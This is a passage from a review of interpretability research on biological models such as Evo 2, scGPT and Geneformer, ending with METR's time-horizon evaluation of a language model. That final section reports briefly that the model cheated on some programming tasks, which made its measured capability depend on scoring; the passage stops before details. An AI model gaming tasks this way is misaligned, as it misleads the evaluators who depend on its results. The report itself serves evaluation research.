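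One of the resulting labels describes latent 2053 as detecting runs of G in stems, the parts of an RNA molecule where two stretches pair up. About 55 percent of its active positions were in stems. This indicates a preference for stems only if stems made up a smaller share of the RNA in the sample. Kim and Nam acknowledge that without known annotations they couldn't tell a meaningful pattern from a correlated one or from noise, and that the choice of threshold, layer and method of combining positions can change which latents stand out. They leave tests that mask or alter the supposed motif for future work.

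In the tests Nagai and colleagues describe, a researcher could delete a motif from many sequences to see whether the latent becomes inactive, insert it into random sequences to see whether the motif alone activates the latent, and move it to see whether position matters. Scrambling the CRISPR spacers was a small test of this kind, and it changed the most natural interpretation of the label.

### Ancestry as distance

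A model can predict the rest of a DNA sequence better if it represents which species the sequence comes from. In Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Pearce and colleagues looked for this information in Evo 2's activations on genomes from more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Related species have similar genes, and similar inputs produce similar activations whatever a model has learned. To avoid this problem, the researchers sampled random regions of 4,000 bases separately from each genome, so they rarely compared versions of the same gene. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 bases of each region, so that Evo 2 always had some earlier context, and then averaged across each species' regions.

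They compared the results with an evolutionary tree based on 120 genes. The distance between two species on this tree is the total length of the branches connecting them. For the activations $u$ and $v$ of two species, they used the angle

$$\theta(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The species lay along a curved surface in activation space, so the researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the angles along the shortest chain of links between any two species. These path lengths rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except for the largest distances, most of which involved one unusual group of bacteria.

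The researchers also trained a linear map from the activations to 10 dimensions in which similarity would directly match evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98 for species used to fit the map and about 0.9 when they held out whole branches of the tree. The lower correlation for held-out branches suggests some overfitting, but it is high enough to show that the map had not merely memorised the tree. The 10 dimensions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between the species' averages.

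Evo 2 may represent ancestry through simple statistics of the genome. Pearce and colleagues could predict a species' position in the 10 dimensions from how often combinations of up to four bases occurred in its genome, again with a correlation of about 0.9. They compare this to recognising an author's style. The lineage tags in the training data may have helped too, by training Evo 2 to connect names with styles of DNA. Comparing Evo 2 with a model trained without the tags would show how much they contributed.

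The researchers think SAEs capture such curved structures poorly. An SAE might split a continuous family tree across many latents, each covering a few branches. A list of those latents wouldn't show the distances between species.

Pearce and colleagues did not test whether Evo 2's predictions depend on these distances, but an experiment by Brixi and colleagues shows that they depend on something related, the organism's genetic code. Most organisms use the codons TAA, TAG and TGA to end a protein, but many ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use only TGA. Brixi and colleagues placed different stop codons in the middle of genes and measured how much this lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. Evo 2 distinguished the two codes correctly, but for ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding sequence. It might have identified the organism from general patterns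 in its DNA, or it might have used the presence of TAA and TAG in nearby genes at positions where they couldn't be stops.

### Two hundred bases at a time

CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (October 2026), a small study published as a blog post without peer review, examines whether Evo 2's latents can help map which genes control which others. The researchers ran 1,500 snippets of 200 bases through the model: 100 promoters, 100 gene starts and 100 stretches between genes from each of five species. They reduced the latents for each snippet to one "fingerprint" and trained a simple classifier to sort the fingerprints. The table uses the same ranking score as Hinjos and Urcelay's test of single units, so guessing gives 0.5.

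| Species | Promoter against start of gene | Promoter against DNA between genes |
|---|---|---|
| Arabidopsis | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| Potato | 0.763 | 0.707 |
| Rice | 0.636 | 0.616 |
| Human | 0.545 | near chance |
| Mouse | 0.500 | near chance |

Telling species apart was much easier. Given only promoters, the classifier scored 1.000 for every pair of a plant and an animal, and for rice against either of the other plants. It scored 0.906 for arabidopsis against potato and 0.774 for human against mouse. CAIRN Institute concludes that the latents sort DNA mainly by its branch of the tree of life and secondarily by its role within a genome.

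That fits what Pearce and colleagues found, but CAIRN's summary of each snippet may have hidden much of what Evo 2 represents about genes. The latent for the end of an exon is active on a single base. A fingerprint that averages over 200 positions keeps only 1/200 of that signal, but it keeps the full strength of a latent that responds to the general style of the DNA. A fingerprint that takes the highest value instead gives one stray activation as much weight as a real one. Both kinds lose the order of events along the DNA, which is much of what distinguishes a promoter from a gene.

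CAIRN's description of the fingerprints also can't be entirely right. CAIRN writes that at most 64 latents are active in any one sequence, but 64 is the SAE's average for a single base. The post also reports that around 5,000 to 6,000 latents differed strongly (effect size above 0.8) between distant species, based on 50 promoters from each. To reach that effect size, a latent active in only one of the two species must be active in at least 13 of that species' 50 promoters. At 64 latents per promoter, the 100 promoters would have at most 6,400 activations in total, enough for fewer than 500 such latents. Either the fingerprints contain many more latents than CAIRN says, or the counts of differing latents are wrong.

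The snippets were also short. Evo 2 uses only the bases before each position, so it had about 100 bases of context on average. Pearce and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 bases of each region to let the model's representations develop. Brixi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a position lay in an exon, using Evo 2's activation at that position and up to 8,192 bases of context. It scored between 0.82 and 0.99 across eight species, including human and mouse. Recognising exons is a different task from recognising promoters, but the result shows that Evo 2's activations contain plenty of information about mammalian genes. CAIRN's score of 0.500 for mouse applies only to its fingerprints of short snippets, not to Evo 2 itself.

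The most important question in CAIRN was whether a regulatory protein switches a gene on or off. CAIRN compared the promoters of 50 genes of each kind, with scores of 0.506 for arabidopsis and 0.570 for humans. With groups this small, chance can move a score up or down by about 0.06, so neither differs clearly from the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the test could also have missed a weak effect. CAIRN suggests that the promoter doesn't contain the answer, because one protein can activate a gene that another represses through the same DNA. If so, no model that receives only the promoter could succeed, and we can't learn anything about Evo 2 from its failure.

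### What the capability tests establish

Most of the evidence about what Evo 2 can do comes from the probabilities it assigns to sequences. Brixi and colleagues changed single bases around the starts of thousands of genes and calculated

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{mutated sequence}) - \log p(\text{original sequence}).$$

A large negative value means that Evo 2 assigns the mutation a low probability. The values fell sharply at start codons. After the start codon, they followed a three-base pattern, with smaller effects at the third base of each codon, where a change often leaves the amino acid the same. Evo 2 has clearly learned these regularities, and showing this did not require access to its activations.

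Without extra training, the same score helped distinguish harmful from harmless mutations in people. The two versions of Evo 2 ranked fourth and fifth among the models tested on single-base changes in the protein-coding parts of genes, and first on mutations outside those parts. For *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations, with laboratory results as labels, did better than the probabilities alone. Part of the classifier's success comes from those labels, but the comparison shows that a score based on the output probabilities may use only some of the relevant information in the model.

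For safety reasons, the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, from the training data. They then tested whether this had limited the model. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of these viruses, its scores for mutations in their proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and its attempts to complete their proteins were close to random. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year, repeats these results as evidence that the exclusion worked and adds that future models will need further safety work.

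For DNA, a model that gives all four bases the same probability has a perplexity of 4. High perplexity establishes that the model predicts the sequences badly on average. The average can hide exceptions. If a model predicted 5 percent of bases with certainty and guessed the rest, its perplexity would be

$$4^{0.95} \approx 3.73,$$

which is close to guessing throughout, although the few predictable bases might be the ones that matter most. Low perplexity is no better as a measure of biological knowledge. A model that copied repeats perfectly and guessed everything else would have a perplexity of 2 on a sequence that was half repeats, without knowing what any of it does.

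The correlation with mutation effects comes closer to measuring a useful ability. Researchers check whether the model's $\Delta$ ranks the mutated versions of a protein in a similar order to laboratory measurements from deep mutational scanning. A correlation near zero shows that $\Delta$ is no use for ranking those mutations. The model may still have relevant information, since $\Delta$ combines everything that makes a sequence probable, including patterns typical of the species, and the experiment may have measured only one aspect of how the protein works. A positive correlation can mislead too, because a model can rank mutations well just by detecting which positions rarely change during evolution.

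Both measures use only the model's output, which can leave out some of what the activations contain. The hand-built network, for example, computes a number and then multiplies it by zero. Poor scores are good evidence that the released model will perform poorly when used in the tested way. They can't establish what the activations contain, and, like any failed test, they don't set an upper limit on ability. Wei, Siegel and Henderson later reported in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that knowledge withheld from training could persist inside a model, although they considered the resulting abilities modest.

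### What knowing the mechanism would add

Leaving out data limits a model only to the extent that it can't learn the same things from the remaining data. All organisms share ancestors, and many use the same genetic code, so some of what a model learns from one group will apply to others. How much applies depends on the mechanism the model has learned. A model that stores separate statistics for each family of sequences should do badly on a family absent from its training data, and worse than a model that has learned rules common to many families. Zhang and colleagues tried to determine which of these mechanisms ESM-2 uses but could not settle the question completely. No comparable analysis exists of how Evo 2, a much larger model trained on more varied data, reaches its predictions.

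The stop codons offer a harmless way to see what such an analysis could predict. Suppose researchers rewrote ordinary bacterial genes so that they consistently used a genetic code found in no living organism. Evo 2 should adapt to the new code if it infers the code from how the surrounding genes use each codon, but it should fail if it recognises ciliates and applies a stored rule for them. Researchers who knew the mechanism could predict the result, so the experiment would test their explanation as well as the model. The current latents don't allow this because they show where Evo 2 is active on known features, but not how it combines those features into a prediction.

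Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, lists transfer between organisms among the most important open questions about biological models. Restricting a small set of data could reduce risk without much harm to other research if a worrying ability comes only from that set, but it would achieve much less if a model can learn the same ability from data on distantly related organisms. Aharony also asks what makes biological models improve, since larger ones don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Readers can therefore learn little about what a model can do from catalogues that record its size and whether its weights are public.

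Aharony is unsure how large the gap in research is, and suggests a single experiment might close it. The post also considers reasons the work might matter less than it seems. General-purpose AI might replace specialised biological models, or laboratory skills and equipment might remain the main obstacle to misuse. The most direct evidence on the first possibility comes from *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that tested seven language models as agents. The models could often choose and run specialised biological tools, but not reliably.

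A full account of Evo 2's mechanism would explain only what the model predicts or generates. For example, Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate 250 mitochondrial genomes, and annotation software found the right numbers of genes in them. Neither the software nor a map of Evo 2's latents can show whether any of these genomes would work in a cell.

The developers tested another set of designs in the laboratory. They wanted DNA that would be open in some places, where the cell's machinery could reach it, and tightly packed in others. Evo 2 generated pieces of 128 bases, and two supervised models, Enformer and Borzoi, predicted how open each would be. The developers kept the best pieces, had Evo 2 continue from them, and repeated this until they had sequences of almost 20,000 bases whose open regions spelled short messages in Morse code. When they replaced Evo 2's pieces with random ones,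 the search worked less well and the two supervised models' predictions differed more, so Evo 2 contributed more than a supply of random sequences would have.

According to the Arc Institute, collaborators then inserted designs into mouse stem cells and measured where the DNA was open. The measurements distinguished the intended open and closed regions with ranking scores of 0.92 to 0.95. Designing DNA that would be open in one type of human cell but not another was harder, and only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

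## Checking explanations of scGPT against a known gene network

Nearly every cell in a person's body has the same genome, so Evo 2 would receive the same DNA for a neuron as for a white blood cell. Single-cell models learn instead from measurements of which genes each cell is using. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes two of the best known. scGPT learned from about 33 million human cells by predicting hidden gene-expression values from the visible ones. Geneformer learned from about 30 million cells and receives only the order of the genes, from most to least active. A third model, Cell2Sentence, is an ordinary language model that its developers trained further on cells written as lists of gene names, with the most active first.

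Biologists hope that models like scGPT have learned how genes control each other. If they have, a researcher could use one to predict how switching off a gene would affect a cell, without doing the experiment.

### Why the true network is hard to observe

A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes control which others. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. Each arrow on the map runs from a regulator to one of its targets and has a strength and a sign, positive if the regulator raises the target's activity and negative if it lowers it.

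Measurements of undisturbed cells show mainly which genes vary together. If gene A activates gene B, the two rise and fall together, but they would also do so if B activated A or if a third gene controlled both. A model that fills in hidden values can use the association in all three cases, and its training loss does not favor the true direction.

Disturbing the genes gives better evidence. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers alter different genes in different cells and then measure the RNA of each cell. The results still mix direct and indirect effects. Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 with strength 2, gene 2 represses gene 3 with strength 0.5, and each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. If gene 1 receives a constant push of 1, the changes from the normal levels settle at

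$$x_1 = 1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 = 2, \qquad x_3 = -0.5\,x_2 = -1.$$

Gene 3 responds although gene 1 doesn't regulate it directly. If we add a direct link of strength 1 from gene 1 to gene 3, the two routes cancel, giving $x_3 = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 = 0$, so gene 3 doesn't respond even though the link is real.

Databases of known gene links provide only a partial check on a model's explanations. TRRUST, which lists published links between human transcription factors and their targets, contains only a fraction of the true links. A link that operates in one type of cell may also be absent from another, so when an explanation disagrees with the database, either could be wrong.

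Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, dealt with this problem in two ways. They first studied cell type recognition, a task for which biologists already know many of the relevant genes. They then simulated cells from a gene network they had designed themselves, so they could compare explanations of a model with every true link in the network.

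### How relevance propagation divides a prediction

Their main tool was layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, an attribution method that starts from one output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. In its basic form, an input $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j x_j w_{jk}}\, R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the next layer and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from the input to that unit. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what each input added to it.

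Take a small network with two inputs, $A = 2$ and $B = 1$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A + B) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(A - B) = 1, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5.$$

The first hidden unit contributes 6 to the output and the second contributes −1. $A$ receives two thirds of the 6, which is 4, and $B$ receives the other 2. In the second unit, $A$ supplied 2 and $B$ supplied −1, so dividing the unit's contribution of −1 in proportion gives −2 to $A$ and +1 to $B$. The totals are 2 for $A$ and 3 for $B$, which add up to the output of 5.

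These relevance scores don't measure how much the output would change if an input were removed. Setting $A$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, a drop of 3 rather than 2, because the second hidden unit stops at zero instead of becoming negative. Researchers therefore have to check whether relevance reflects what a model depends on.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance scores by masking a cell's genes one at a time, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and comparing how much the model's score fell in each case. For a version of scGPT trained on blood cells, the difference was 5.14 with LRP, 0.89 with a method based on attention and about zero with a random order. They also used this test to choose among versions of LRP, since attention layers need special rules. The relevance scores thus identify genes that matter to the prediction, but the model could still rely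 on genes that no biologist would consider informative.

### Whether cell-type predictions rest on marker genes

Biologists recognise types of cell by the activity of marker genes. CD8A and CD8B, for example, mark several kinds of CD8 T cell. The researchers assembled 61,350 blood cells of four broad types and 22 subtypes, and 61,250 brain cell nuclei of seven types. They left scGPT and Cell2Sentence unchanged, trained linear probes on the models' final activations to predict cell type, and used LRP to trace each prediction back to individual genes.

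To measure agreement with biology, they ranked the genes in each cell by relevance and calculated average precision, which is high when the markers rank near the top. If a cell's three markers rank first, second and sixth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average is 0.83.

Ranking genes by relevance recovered the markers far better than ranking them by expression level, for both families of model and in both tissues. So the probes were not simply relying on the most active genes. For blood subtypes, markers also ranked higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong. This comparison was not possible for the broad types, because no model made more than five mistakes on them.

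The difference between correct and incorrect predictions could help researchers spot unreliable ones, but it may not mean that the model works differently when it is wrong. A cell that the probe mistakes for another subtype probably has low activity in some of that subtype's markers, which leaves less relevance to assign to those genes. The list of markers also favours the models somewhat. The researchers took candidate genes from five outside sources, then assessed how well each gene distinguished the cell types in this same collection of cells. Any classifier that separates those cells well will tend to use such genes.

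In Cell2Sentence, relevance was concentrated on the genes at the start of each list and declined along it, most strongly in the version built on Google's Gemma 2. These genes may matter because they are highly active and informative, or because the language model gives more weight to early positions whatever they contain. Shuffling the list alone cannot separate the two explanations, because the order is the only record of how active each gene is, and shuffling would destroy that information too.

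A marker's relevance also depended on the other genes in the cell. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose four pairs of closely related T cell subtypes, each pair sharing two markers. Effector memory CD4 and CD8 cells, for example, share CCL5 and GZMA. They used an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to combinations of genes. The two shared markers by themselves contributed almost nothing to the choice between subtypes. When the researchers included the markers' interactions with other genes, the contribution was much larger and often favoured one subtype.

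This is biologically plausible, since a gene that marks both subtypes can't distinguish them by its presence alone. But part of the result may come from the method. In a deep model that mixes information from hundreds of genes, only a small share of the combinations will involve just two of them, whichever two the researcher picks. Repeating the analysis with random pairs of genes would show how much of the effect is specific to shared markers.

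### A network of 128 genes

For the second experiment, the researchers simulated cells whose gene activities $x$ change according to

$$dx = (Ax + b + \gamma)\,dt + \sigma\,dw.$$

The matrix $A$ is the regulatory network, and its entry $A_{ji}$ gives the strength of gene $i$'s effect on gene $j$. The vector $b$ sets the normal levels, $\gamma$ is a push on one gene, and the last term is random noise. Each of the 128 genes has ten randomly chosen regulators, for a total of 1,280 links. In a second network, which represents another kind of cell, half of these links are rewired.

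The equation gives two correct answers to compare with an explanation. The direct effect of a perturbation on the other genes is $A\gamma$. Once the cell has settled, the changes balance the perturbation, so the total effect is $-A^{-1}\gamma$. In the three-gene example with the extra link, gene 1's direct effects on genes 2 and 3 are 2 and 1, but its total effects are 2 and 0.

The researchers trained a new scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated unperturbed cells, hiding between a quarter and three quarters of the genes each time. They then joined it to STATE, a model that takes a group of unperturbed cells and a code for the perturbed gene, and predicts how the group would look after the perturbation. For this stage they simulated another 5 million unperturbed cells and about a million perturbed ones, 8,192 for each gene. Real experiments are much smaller. *Predicting transcriptional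 outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two screens of more than 170,000 cells each, with 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations, or more than 100 cells per perturbation.

On new cells, the combined model had a centroid accuracy of 0.962. This means its prediction for a perturbation was, on average, closer to the true average result of that perturbation than to those of 96.2 percent of the other perturbations. For the 20 genes that changed most, the predicted and true changes relative to the average perturbed cell had a correlation of 0.704.

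The model did badly on a more basic measure, its typical error over all genes. Its error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average perturbed cell every time. On the 20 genes that changed most, the model had a lower error than the average (1.123 compared with 1.256), so its extra error came from the other 108. Small false changes in many genes can add up to a large error and still leave the prediction closer to the right perturbation than to the wrong ones. The average scores exactly 0.5 on centroid accuracy because it is the same for every perturbation. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make the model look much better or worse than it is.

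### What relevance recovered of the network

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculated two kinds of relevance. Perturbation relevance measures how much the code for the perturbed gene contributes to each predicted expression value. Gene relevance measures how much that gene's own activity in the unperturbed cell contributes. They tested whether each kind ranked the direct targets first, gave the right direction of change and matched the total effects.

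They compared these with the actual differences between perturbed and unperturbed cells in the simulated data, which show how much can be learned about the network from the data without a model. They also compared them with the differences the model predicted, which can be obtained without access to its workings. To find the scores expected by chance, they rewired the true network 999 times, keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links.

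| Ranking of genes by | Direct targets | Direction of change | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the simulated data | best | best | best |
| Change predicted by the model | weaker | weaker | weaker |
| Perturbation relevance | about the same as predicted change | about the same | slightly better than predicted change |
| Gene relevance | modest, but better than rewired networks | not recovered | not recovered |
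| Effect of masking the perturbed gene | weak | little | little |

Perturbation relevance therefore added little information about the network beyond what the predictions provided. This is unsurprising because the code is the model's only information about which perturbation took place. Removing it lowered the correlation between predicted and true changes over all genes from 0.506 to 0.035.

Gene relevance is the more interesting test. If the model predicted a response by following the regulator's influence on its targets, the regulator's own activity should contribute to the predictions for those targets, in the right direction. The relevance scores matched the direct targets in the known network better than those in any of the 999 rewired networks, but the advantage was modest and the directions were wrong about as often as expected by chance. This route through the model carries some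 information about the network, perhaps the associations that scGPT learned from unperturbed cells, but it doesn't reproduce how the simulated genes control each other.

### How the model can predict without the network

A model could make accurate predictions without learning the gene network, because training included every perturbation in both kinds of cell and only the individual test cells were new. It could instead learn a table of the average response to each of the 128 perturbations in each kind of cell, which would have 256 rows and represent no links between genes. The experiment does not show that scGPT and STATE store such a table, but their predictions are not enough to tell whether they do this or calculate each response through the network. The weak results for gene relevance make the network calculation less likely.

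A better test than new combinations of perturbations would be to cut one link in the network, give the model unperturbed cells from the altered version and ask it to predict the responses to perturbations. A model could adapt if it infers the links from those cells, but not if it relies on a stored table of effects. New combinations would help less because the effects of two perturbations add up in this simulation, since $-A^{-1}(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)$ is the sum of the separate effects, so a model could still succeed by adding entries from the table.

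Relevance was more useful as a sign of which predictions to trust. For each perturbation, the researchers calculated the share of relevance that fell on the perturbation code rather than on the cells' genes. This share had a rank correlation of 0.897 with how well the model predicted that perturbation. Visible properties of the prediction, such as how large the changes were, might explain some of the correlation, but it was still 0.666 after the researchers accounted for three such properties. Someone using the model on a real cell could calculate the share without knowing the right answer, although nobody has yet shown that the same relationship holds for real perturbations.

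### How the verdict depends on the comparison

In practice, a biologist would know only a few links. The researchers imitated this by taking the six genes that responded most to each perturbation and revealing only which of those six were direct targets. They then counted how many of the revealed targets appeared among the 20 genes with the highest scores.

By this measure, the model improved with training. After five of the 20 passes through the data, its perturbation relevance was already better than that of models with random weights, but its predicted changes were not. Models with random weights serve as the baseline because a network's design can produce patterns before any training. Evidence that the model was learning about the perturbations therefore appeared in its relevance scores before it appeared in its predictions.

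The evidence that the scores had found regulatory links depended on how the researchers defined chance. Every method clearly beat scores for randomly chosen targets, and also beat the same scores after the researchers shuffled the perturbations. But no method did significantly better on the true network than on networks rewired without changing each gene's number of links.

A simple example shows how all this can be true at once. Suppose a method ranks the six most responsive genes at the top but does not separate direct targets from the others. If two of the six are direct targets, both are in its top 20 and it scores 100 percent. Two genes drawn at random from the other 127 genes would score about 16 percent on average, so the method looks very successful. But it would also score 100 percent if we replaced the two targets with any other two of the six. The method has identified genes that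 respond strongly, which is easier than identifying genes that the regulator controls directly.

The choice of reference also matters. Gene relevance beat the rewired versions when the reference was the complete network, but not when it was only the links among the six most responsive genes. A biologist with a short list of known targets, most of them found because they respond strongly, is in the second situation and could easily report a discovery that a stricter comparison would not support.

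### Simple predictions on real cells

On real perturbations, single-cell models have had trouble beating very simple rules. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested scGPT, Geneformer and five other deep-learning models. In one experiment, laboratory researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest useful rule adds the two separate effects:

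$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the results of changing each gene alone and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the unperturbed state. Every model made substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs at all. The rule can't predict cases where two genes together do something unexpected, and these are the cases for which a model would be most valuable. But none of the models found them better than a rule that predicted no change.

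No model consistently beat the average of the training perturbations at predicting the effects of perturbing a single gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that scGPT's predictions for most genes did not vary with the perturbation. They used only four datasets, all from cell lines, but others found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, beat the leading deep-learning models with a simple baseline, and *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as scGPT and two other methods over ten datasets. The large models do better on the measures used in some later benchmarks, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

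The only approach that consistently performed best was a linear model first trained on data from a separate perturbation experiment. Training on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random starting values, as one would expect if data from such cells mostly show which genes vary together rather than the direction of influence between them.

### Attention as evidence of regulation

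Researchers have often looked for regulatory links in a model's attention, assuming that a gene should attend to the genes that control it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that attention is the same whichever output one wants to explain and covers only one step of the computation. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested that assumption on Geneformer and scGPT with data from real perturbations.

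For each perturbed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention and checked whether those whose activity changed ranked highest. A random ranking would score 0.5. The table compares attention in Geneformer with the ordinary correlation between genes and with statistics that ignore which gene was perturbed.

| Ranking of genes by | Leukaemia cells (K562) | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
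| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the perturbed gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the gene varies between cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variation, average level and share of zero readings | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The same three plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Genes that vary a lot are more likely to show a detectable change after any perturbation. Attention did better than chance largely because it reflects such properties, and it added nothing beyond them. If the comparison had left out simple statistics, the score of 0.747 in retinal cells would look like good evidence that Geneformer had learned gene regulation.

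Attention may still contain information about regulation despite this result. Kendiukhov claimed in the title of an earlier version, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, that attention captures no unique regulatory signal. The journal version limits the claim to predicting which genes respond to a perturbation. It also reports that attention in Geneformer's late layers ranks known targets in TRRUST above other genes, with a score of about 0.65 to 0.67 for nine transcription factors. The two findings are compatible because a gene can be a true target and not respond, as the three-gene example shows.

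Again, how much of this second signal appears to be real depends on the control. Attention kept 97 percent of its ability to recover TRRUST links when Kendiukhov controlled for how similarly two genes are expressed, but lost about 76 percent of it when the control was each gene's own expression statistics.

Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from Geneformer to test whether the ones that best match known links matter most. Removing the top 50 of the 324 heads had no significant effect on the score for attention in layer 13, which was 0.704, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. If Kendiukhov took the score from layer 13 throughout, removing heads in later layers could not have changed it, because the model had already computed layer 13's attention weights. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. Heads that match known links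 tend to be in the late layers, so the comparison between the top 50 heads and the random ones may have the same fault.

The corresponding test on scGPT is more informative because removing heads did lower the score. Removing the 20 heads that best matched known regulatory links lowered the score less than removing 20 random heads in immune and kidney cells, and more in brain cells. All three differences were within the variation between random sets of heads. The best-matching heads are apparently no more important to the rest of the model than other heads.

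### Latents that match pathways but not targets

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show the same contrast between recognising biology and representing gene regulation. Kendiukhov trained them on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and compared the genes that most activated each latent with databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulatory links. Depending on the layer, 45 to 59 percent of Geneformer's latents and 29 to 34 percent of scGPT's matched at least one entry. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64 percent of latents from another model, AIDO.Cell, had a significant match, compared with 34 percent of the raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that some latents reflect technical properties of the measurements rather than biology.

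Interventions support some of the matches. When Kendiukhov deleted single latents in Geneformer, the predictions for genes in the matching pathway typically changed 2.4 times as much as the predictions for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no difference, but it set every gene's expression to the same value, so the result is weak evidence about how scGPT handles real cells.

Kendiukhov then gave Geneformer data from cells in which laboratory researchers had reduced the activity of one gene. Of 100 such perturbations, 92 changed at least one latent. But the latents that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. A new SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5 of 48. None of these five was among the original three, which suggests that the factors that passed did so by chance.

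Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer lacks the regulatory information because better data for the SAE made little difference. The test doesn't establish this, since it might have missed links that Geneformer does represent. It used only 20 cells for each perturbation and an incomplete list of targets, and on average fewer than three latents responded.

A simulated network could settle this, because every target is known and the number of cells is unlimited. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) used simulated data to test whether SAEs recover the variables that generated it, much as researchers did with toy networks whose features they had chosen. Repeating Kendiukhov's test on the 128-gene model would show how often the test finds regulatory links when the data contain all of them. The researcher would also need a model known to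 use the links, perhaps one built by hand, to be sure that a low score meant the links were missing.

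## Why the measured capability of GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the scoring

Whether scGPT seemed to have learned a gene network depended on what researchers compared it with. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had a similar difficulty in June 2026 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The longest programming task the model could complete was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR had to judge the model's ability from its outputs and raw written reasoning, which OpenAI had provided, without an account of how the model worked.

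### How METR turns task results into hours

METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

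METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. There are more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve. If $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, the curve has the form

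$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task becomes twice as long. When $t = h$, the right-hand side is zero and the probability is 0.5.

Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on one-hour tasks and in 2 of 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 9 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of $81 = 3^4$ over four doublings of task length, so on the curve each doubling divides them by 3. This gives a success rate of 75% at two hours, 50% at four hours and 25% at eight. The 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and the 80% horizon is one hour and 40 minutes. METR's own fit also weights the tasks and uses regularization, which discourages extreme curves.

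No task in this example takes four hours, so the horizon comes entirely from the curve. The horizon can also hide large differences in success between tasks. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

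The human times behind METR's time horizons also need careful interpretation. METR compares them to those of a new employee or a contractor, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases in the horizon.

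### Three scores for the same runs

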